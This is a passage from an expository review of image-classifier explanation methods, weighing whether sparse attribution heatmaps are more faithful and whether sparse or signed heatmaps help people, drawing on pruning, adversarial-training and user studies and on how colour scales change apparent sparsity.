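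Replacing the all-zero reference with a generated one raised all three measures on every dataset, as the argument for sparsity predicts. But on MNIST the Gini index barely rose, while the AOPC more than doubled. Shih and colleagues suspect that the all-zero reference gave sparse heatmaps because it wrongly hid key features. When the reference is black, Integrated Gradients ignores black pixels, so the heatmap for a 0 leaves out the black area where another stroke would turn it into a 6.

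The heatmaps based on many training images were the least sparse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet they had the highest single-pixel faithfulness on all three datasets and the highest AOPC on CIFAR-10.

Shih and colleagues also report Gini indices for DeepLIFT and Occlusion, but these are hard to use. With an all-zero reference, the black background alone should put the index for digits at about 0.8 or more. The reported values are 0.05 and 0.06, so the calculation must have differed, perhaps because the scores were rescaled.

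### Pruning the explanation

If small scores are mostly noise, deleting them should leave a heatmap at least as faithful as before. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, provide a direct test, because their method changes the explanation and leaves the network alone. At each hidden layer it works as follows:

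1. Compute the relevance of every neuron with ordinary LRP.
2. Sort the positive relevances by size and remove the smallest ones, up to a fraction p of the positive total. Do the same for the negative relevances.
3. Give the removed relevance to the remaining neurons, and continue to the next layer.

Suppose four neurons have relevances of 50, 30, 15 and 5, and p is 0.2. The method removes the 15 and the 5, which add up to a fifth of the total. The simpler version, PLRP-λ, then multiplies the other two by 1.25, which gives 62.5 and 37.5. The Gini index rises from 0.38 to 0.56, but the total is still 100, so checking conservation would not reveal that anything was removed.

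The second version, PLRP-M, sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and applies the LRP rule again. This stays closer to the original method but can reverse the signs of relevance values. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its inputs contribute 4, 1 and −3, the basic rule gives them 20, 5 and −15. If PLRP-M removes the first input because its total relevance across all neurons was small, the remaining contributions add up to −2, and the other two inputs receive −5 and 15.

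Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested both versions on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with values of p from 0 to 0.95. They used photographs with exact object outlines and, for most measures, also 3,900 ImageNet images. The Gini index rose steeply even for p below 0.2. The share of relevance inside the outline also rose, but fell at higher values of p, when the method began to remove relevance from the object itself.

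Pruning made the heatmaps slightly less faithful than ordinary LRP in a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, except for PLRP-M with p below 0.3. Of the two versions, PLRP-λ produced sparser and better localised heatmaps, while PLRP-M stayed closer to ordinary LRP in faithfulness. At p = 0.15, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score about as steeply as with ordinary LRP, and most of the loss in faithfulness came later, when less important pixels were removed.

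Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since their goal was to keep only the most important features. It still counts against the four-step argument, because if the removed relevance had been noise, removing it should not have worsened the ranking of the less important pixels. However, the differences are small, and the researchers warn that the results of such tests depend on how one alters the image.

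Their second experiment is more favourable to pruning. They trained networks on artificial 250-letter DNA sequences with known patterns planted in them. Pruning moved relevance onto the planted patterns and kept some letters in them that had scored lower than the noise elsewhere. A simple threshold on the finished heatmap would have deleted those letters before the noise. So pruning in the hidden layers can remove some real noise. They did not test faithfulness in this experiment, because a small change to a DNA letter has no clear meaning.

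### Training a network that has sparser heatmaps

Adversarial training can also make heatmaps sparser. Before the network trains on an image, an algorithm changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Chalasani and colleagues found that this raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients heatmaps by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively.

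A linear model shows why. If the score is Σ_i w_i x_i + b, the worst change lowers the score of the correct class by

ε · Σ_i |w_i|

Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Only strongly predictive pixels improve the classification enough to offset the penalty on large weights. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, in single-layer networks, a training step on average shrinks the weights of features whose association with the class is weaker than ε. In these networks, sparse weights give a sparse heatmap.

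Suppose ordinary training produces weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and adversarial training produces 3, 0, 0 and 0. For an image whose four pixels all equal 1, the heatmaps are (3, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0), with Gini indices of 0.25 and 0.75. Each heatmap is exactly faithful to its own network, but the sparser one would leave out half the score if it were used to explain the first network. It is sparser because the second network uses fewer pixels, so the difference in sparsity doesn't show which heatmap is more faithful. Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity and accuracy in these experiments, but not faithfulness.

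Their result also counts against step 2. If ordinary training leaves many weak features with substantial weights, then an ordinarily trained network relies slightly on each of many pixels, and a faithful heatmap must be diffuse.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They study a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training and equals it for certain loss functions. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Several classifiers may share that lowest loss. Among them, training selects one that minimises

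average of Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i| + α · (complexity of f)

where f is the class score and α a constant. Penalising a sum of absolute values favours gradients with a few large entries and many zeros. This sum appears because the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. A limit on the total Euclidean length of the change would lead to a penalty on the gradient's length, which does not favour zeros. In a two-dimensional example where several decision boundaries were equally good, ordinary training produced a wavy boundary. Adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two inputs matters. Even with equal accuracy, then, the two kinds of training can select different classifiers.

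In practice accuracy often isn't equal. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report the following for plain gradient heatmaps:

| Images | Gini index, ordinary training | Gini index, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
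| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 96.3% | 70.8% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A network that loses 10 to 25 points of accuracy makes its decisions differently. When the researchers altered the image slightly, the heatmaps of the adversarially trained networks also changed more, relative to the change in the network's output. Bhusal and colleagues reduced this instability by adding a layer that blurs the feature maps, with little loss of sparsity.

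Ilyas and colleagues argue that researchers cannot pursue explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful without considering how the model is trained, and Chalasani and colleagues quote them with approval. On that view, anyone who wants a sparse and faithful heatmap should first build a network that uses few pixels.

### Pruned networks

Pruning a network means removing some of its weights, usually the smallest, and can be followed by further training. This makes the weights sparse, but not necessarily the heatmaps. Chalasani and colleagues had already found that directly penalising the absolute values of deep networks' weights raised the Gini index of the heatmaps by only 0.004 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

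In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette in several rounds. After each round they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 per cent even with 70 per cent of the weights removed. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels.

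| Heatmap | Sparsity peaks at | Faithfulness peaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 10% of weights removed | about 20% |
| Integrated Gradients | about 20% | 50 to 70% |

For Integrated Gradients, pruning up to 20 per cent made the heatmaps sparser but hardly changed their faithfulness. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30 per cent, when sparsity had stopped rising and the heatmaps had begun to look noisier.

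Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, found an even clearer separation between sparsity and faithfulness in VGG-16 networks that recognise traffic signs. On American signs, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01, and pruning individual weights before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06. Yet for gradient heatmaps, all of these pruned networks did better on ROAD than the unpruned one. The only pruned network that didn't had lost whole filters before training, and its heatmaps were also much less sparse, with an index 0.21 lower. Adversarial training, which is supposed to make heatmaps sparser, lowered the index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on German ones.

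Both studies compare heatmaps of different networks, which makes "more faithful" hard to interpret. A pruned network may lose accuracy faster no matter which pixels one removes. Samek and colleagues saw a related effect on CIFAR-10, where the AOPC rose with the network's accuracy across several stages of training. A score from a removal test therefore depends on the network as well as the heatmap.

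A random removal order on each network helps to separate the two. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) ran this check on pruned vision transformers, using 2,000 images. On the insertion test, the original network's heatmaps beat a random order by 0.20. Further training without pruning raised this lead to 0.32, a larger change than pruning brought. Training pruned networks to imitate a larger one (distillation) added 0.05 with 70 per cent of the weights removed and 0.03 with 90 per cent. But the pruned networks did worse than the original when the insertion score was divided by the network's confidence in the intact image. Whether pruning made the heatmaps more faithful therefore depends on the correction used.

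### Sparsity and faithfulness in the same experiment

Mehrotra and colleagues measured both properties for six attribution methods on four networks, using ImageNet photographs and, separately, photographs of birds. Their own method, H-Sets, scores groups of features, as do two of the methods they compared it with. Archipelago gives a whole image region one score, and MoXI works with square patches. Higher ROAD scores are better.

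| Network and images | Method | Gini index | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, birds | Archipelago | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| VGG-16, birds | H-Sets | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Archipelago | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | H-Sets | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | MoXI | 0.96 | 0.33 |
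| MobileNet, ImageNet | H-Sets | 0.95 | 0.37 |

H-Sets had the highest ROAD score in all eight combinations of network and dataset, and usually the highest Gini index. But on the bird photographs, Archipelago was almost as sparse as H-Sets, and its ROAD score was only a tenth as high. It also scored far below Integrated Gradients, whose heatmaps are diffuse. One reason may be that all the pixels in an Archipelago region share one score, so ROAD removes them in an arbitrary order.

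The published averages also allow a rough check of step 4. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the Gini index and the ROAD score is positive in all eight combinations, from 0.26 to 0.75. Most of this correlation is due to H-Sets. Among the other five methods, it ranges from −0.22 to 0.67 and is negative in four combinations. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the figures give little reason to expect the sparser of two arbitrary heatmaps to be the better one.

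Variations of H-Sets give a cleaner comparison, because most of the method stays the same. They show that a sparser heatmap can be more or less faithful, depending on what is changed. H-Sets normally uses outlines from a separate segmentation model to keep each set of pixels within one part of the picture. Without the outlines, its heatmaps of birds became sparser on all four networks, with the Gini index rising by 0.03 to 0.05. The ROAD score fell by 0.04 to 0.09 on three networks and rose by 0.02 on the fourth. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can become too sparse and discard relevant evidence. Raising the cap on the size of each set, however, made the heatmaps both less sparse and slightly less faithful, as described earlier.

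### Sparsity as a tie-breaker and as a finding

A defender of sparsity can give up step 4 and keep a more modest rule, which is to prefer the sparser of two equally faithful heatmaps. Samek and colleagues use the criterion this way. The rule is sensible because additional marks that don't help to predict anything about the network only take up the reader's attention.

The rule of preferring the sparser of two tied heatmaps depends on what counts as a tie. Equal scores on a ranking test are not enough. All the heatmaps of the three-pixel network scored equally on such a test, although the sparsest leaves blank two pixels that account for a third of the class score. When evidence is redundant, the sparser heatmap may also show only one of two copies.

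The rival position is that sparsity is a property of the network, to be measured. Some networks rely on a few pixels and others on large areas of the image, and adversarial training can make a network of one kind more like the other. A heatmap can show this difference only if the attribution method does not fix the sparsity in advance. H-Sets and pruned LRP both largely fix it before they are applied to an image, H-Sets by capping the number of pixels and pruned LRP through its fraction p.

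This position has a weakness too, since every attribution method influences how sparse its heatmaps are. LRP at β = 0, for example, can give a diffuse heatmap even for a network that depends on one small patch. Comparing heatmaps from the same method is safer. If the same rule gives a Gini index of 0.9 for one class and 0.5 for another, the difference may reflect the network or the area of the evidence. Removing all the faint pixels at once can show whether the network used them. Someone who wants a sparser display can still hide the faint pixels and state what share of the total relevance they held.

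## Whether sparse or signed heatmaps help people

Many papers assume that people find sparse heatmaps easier to read. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, describes a good heatmap as typically focusing on a few distinct areas and so having low entropy. Suwal and colleagues write that higher sparsity leads to "more comprehensible and human-friendly explanations", but did not test this on users.

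*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how researchers tried to make the first gradient heatmaps "clearer", and quotes one team that judged the results by eye because no ground truth existed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues warn that judging heatmaps by eye alone can mislead.

"Easier to read" can mean that people like a heatmap, that it helps them predict the network's output, or that they do a task better with it. Heatmaps often achieve one of these without the others. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications and notes that heatmaps often raised people's trust in an AI system without improving the results they got with it.

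### What people prefer

In pilot studies for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues showed people heatmaps from LRP and from LIME, which marks whole patches of an image. Most participants preferred LRP because it follows the contours of objects. This is a preference for fine detail, which a heatmap can have whether or not it is sparse.

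Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third pixel-level method after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. This suggests that people dislike scattered marks, but it also means the main experiment could not show whether people do worse with such heatmaps.

People can also like explanations that mislead them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. On average, participants would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points in high-risk uses. Yet participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for a bird classifier accepted 72 per cent of its correct predictions and 67 per cent of its incorrect ones.

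### Predicting the network's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps teach people how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online and ran three experiments, each with about 30 people per condition. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the procedure twice.

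In the first experiment, the classifier used the background, such as snow, to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table shows accuracy relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1.34 means 34 per cent more correct answers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

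| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues then checked whether simpler heatmaps were more useful, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed JPEG file. The link was strong for huskies and wolves, where the simplest method, Grad-CAM, helped most. The result was inconclusive for leaves, and no heatmap helped for foxes.

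This is the most direct evidence that simple heatmaps help people, but it concerns smoothness more than sparsity. Grad-CAM produces broad, soft patches, which compress well but aren't especially sparse. On the satellite images discussed earlier, it had a lower Gini index than LRP, meaning its heatmaps were less sparse. A broad patch is enough to show that a classifier relies on snow. The leaves required attention to veins and edges, and for them only the three finer-grained methods (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) were significantly better than no heatmap. The most readable level of detail seems to depend on the size of the image features that matter.

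More faithful heatmaps were not more useful either. Scores on the deletion test had a weak and possibly negative relationship with how much a method helped people. Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox heatmaps failed because they show which parts of the image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much when both species have similar ears.

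Alqaraawi and colleagues tested signed heatmaps made with LRP at β = 1, which showed evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. Their 64 participants saw 12 example images at a time and predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new one. Those who saw heatmaps with the examples were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over the 14 questions. The heatmaps drew people's attention to specific features that the network responded to. No group saw heatmaps at β = 0 or with the blue removed, so the experiment can't show whether the negative scores helped.

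Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on how well people can weigh red against blue. They used BagNet, a classifier that computes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants saw four of these heatmaps and had to identify the predicted class, which meant finding the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

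| Images | Participants right when BagNet was correct | Participants right when BagNet was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

People were right at most half the time, even though the heatmaps contained all the information needed to be right every time. For birds that BagNet misclassified, their answers were not clearly better than guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for BagNet's top classes look alike to people. If so, people may struggle to judge a class score from a signed heatmap even when its values add up to exactly that score.

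An earlier experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) had a similar result. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for four images at a time and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Doing a task with a heatmap

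Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay users to decide whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

| Extra information | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
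|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation is designed to produce compact heatmaps. It searches for the 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of pixels that best support the class, then adds the four masks together. On ImageNet, people shown its heatmaps did slightly better than people shown other heatmaps, but the difference was not statistically significant. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse than people shown no heatmap. These results are some evidence against compact heatmaps being generally easier to use.

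A separate program produced the heatmap of the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with that heatmap as with Grad-CAM. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, with results weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur, heatmaps did help. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent for the classifier alone, 84.8 per cent for people who saw only its confidence, and up to 88.8 per cent for people who also saw a heatmap.

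Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps helped people more when they lay on the object. For Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, the correlation between three localisation measures and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. There is therefore little reason to expect people to do better with LRP at β = 1 because it localises better.

A focused heatmap may even mislead people. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants were slightly less accurate at choosing the correct prediction when told the true class of each ImageNet picture. With BagNet, for example, accuracy fell from 38.4 to 34.8 per cent. One explanation the researchers suggest is that knowing the class led people to favour heatmaps that fitted neatly on the object, even when a neat fit was a poor guide to the right answer.

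Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, came closer to varying how much of a heatmap people see. They showed 62 people photographs of faces with only the highest-ranked pixels visible, increasing the share in ten steps from 5 to 60 per cent. Participants said whether each face was happy or angry. At every step up to about 45 per cent, people did best with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. The gap was widest at around 15 per cent. When they gave the network the same partial images, no method was clearly best.

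The experiment varied the number of visible pixels, not the sparsity of the scores, and sparsity can change without altering how the pixels are ranked. The task also measures how well people recognise a face rather than how well they understand the network. A method that picked out the outlines of the mouth and eyes could do well regardless of what the network had used.

Two studies outside image classification, both summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, varied the amount of information people received. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people estimated a linear model's output better when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. The two-feature model was itself simpler, so a short explanation of it was also complete. Bussone and colleagues gave primary care physicians a more or a less detailed explanation of a diagnosis, and those who received more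 detail relied on the system too much. This result supports brevity as a way to limit overtrust, rather than to make explanations easier to read.

None of these studies changed a heatmap's sparsity while keeping the network, method and pixel ranking the same. Müller's review gives some reason to expect sparsity to have a small effect. Müller considered factors including heatmap quality and display, and found that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little impact. The task mattered more. Heatmaps usually helped people judge the AI system only when its prediction was wrong, and helped them judge the image only when the prediction was right.

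### How the display changes apparent sparsity

People see colours and not scores, and the same scores can look sparse or diffuse depending on how a program turns them into colours. Take a heatmap of ten pixels with these scores:

20, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −3, −6

One common choice is to give the largest score full colour and scale the rest in proportion. Another is to clip the scores at a percentile, so that everything beyond it gets full colour. For this heatmap, the 90th percentile of the absolute scores is 6. A program can also show negative scores in a second colour, leave them blank, or take absolute values and show everything in one colour.

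| Display | Colour strength of the ten pixels (%), minus for blue | Pixels at half strength or more |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue, scaled to the largest score | 100, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0, 0, −5, −15, −30 | 1 |
| Red and blue, clipped at 6 | 100, 67, 50, 33, 17, 0, 0, −17, −50, −100 | 5 |
| Red only, clipped at 6 | 100, 67, 50, 33, 17, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Absolute values in one colour, clipped at 6 | 100, 67, 50, 33, 17, 0, 0, 17, 50, 100 | 5 |

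The first display seems to show a decision based on one pixel, and the second a decision with several reasons for and against. The Gini index of the absolute scores is 0.61 in both cases, but computing it from the clipped colours would give 0.45. Clipping also makes the pixel with −6 look as strong as the one with 20. If the display also uses absolute values, these two pixels look identical, although one supports the class and the other counts against it.

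Scaling each heatmap to its own largest score also hides differences between images. If a second heatmap had the same pattern but every score was a tenth as large, the two pictures would look the same. On a shared scale, the second one's strongest pixel would have only 10 per cent of full colour. In their tumour study, Hägele and colleagues dealt with this by dividing all the heatmaps in their analysis by one global maximum. For some illustrations, however, they scaled small patches separately, which makes details visible but prevents readers from comparing the strength of the evidence between patches.

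The same study shows how hiding faint scores can obscure an error. The heatmaps for the skin cancer classifier matched a pathologist's labels less well than those for breast and lung cancer. Hägele and colleagues traced this to two of the five test images, where immune cells inside the tumour received small positive scores. Scaling the heatmaps to the largest score could have made this error almost invisible.

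In another experiment, they placed a coloured square of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of every training image that showed cancer. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy, and its heatmaps concentrated on the square. Concentrated heatmaps were what a reader needed here, because the classifier relied on a tiny area.

Displays that show only the top few per cent of pixels can leave people unable to recognise what they are looking at. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, a longer account of their experiment, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) report that people answered "I don't know" 1,197 times out of 1,860 when 6 per cent of the pixels were visible. Placing a heatmap over a grey copy of the image, as Hägele and colleagues did, keeps the context visible.

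### Reading the blue regions

Blue has two common meanings in heatmaps. In a red-blue display centred on zero, deep blue marks strong evidence against the class, and white or another neutral colour marks pixels with no relevance. Many Grad-CAM pictures instead use a rainbow scale, where blue marks the lowest scores. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so blue there usually means that a region did not matter. Someone used to these pictures could easily dismiss the blue parts of an LRP heatmap as unimportant, when they may contain the main reason the class score is low.

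A red-blue scale can also mislead if its midpoint isn't zero. Suppose a program stretches the colours from the lowest score in the ten-pixel heatmap, −6, to the highest, 20. The neutral colour then falls at 7. The two pixels with no relevance turn blue, and so does the pixel with a score of 4, even though it supports the class. Only one pixel stays red. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by centring their scale on zero and printing a colour bar that explains it.

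Even with a correct scale, readers need to know which class the heatmap explains. In the tumour heatmaps, blue means evidence against "cancer". A negative score doesn't identify another class that the pixel supports. Readers also need to know which rules produced the heatmap, since it may lack blue because the network found no evidence against the class or because the method discards such evidence.

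Evaluations can leave out the blue regions too. Hägele and colleagues used only the positive scores when they compared their heatmaps with the pathologist's labels. This makes sense for finding cancer cells, but the comparison didn't test whether the blue regions were right.

Heatmaps may sometimes be easier to read without negative relevance. In the Alzheimer's study, Böhle and colleagues called the heatmaps with β near 0 "clinically better interpretable" because they focus on positive contributions. They wanted a heatmap to show what points to Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient, and a positive-only heatmap does this without making the reader weigh two colours. They did not test this judgement with clinicians. Still, it counts against equating sparsity with readability, since the heatmaps they found easiest to interpret were the least sparse of those they compared.
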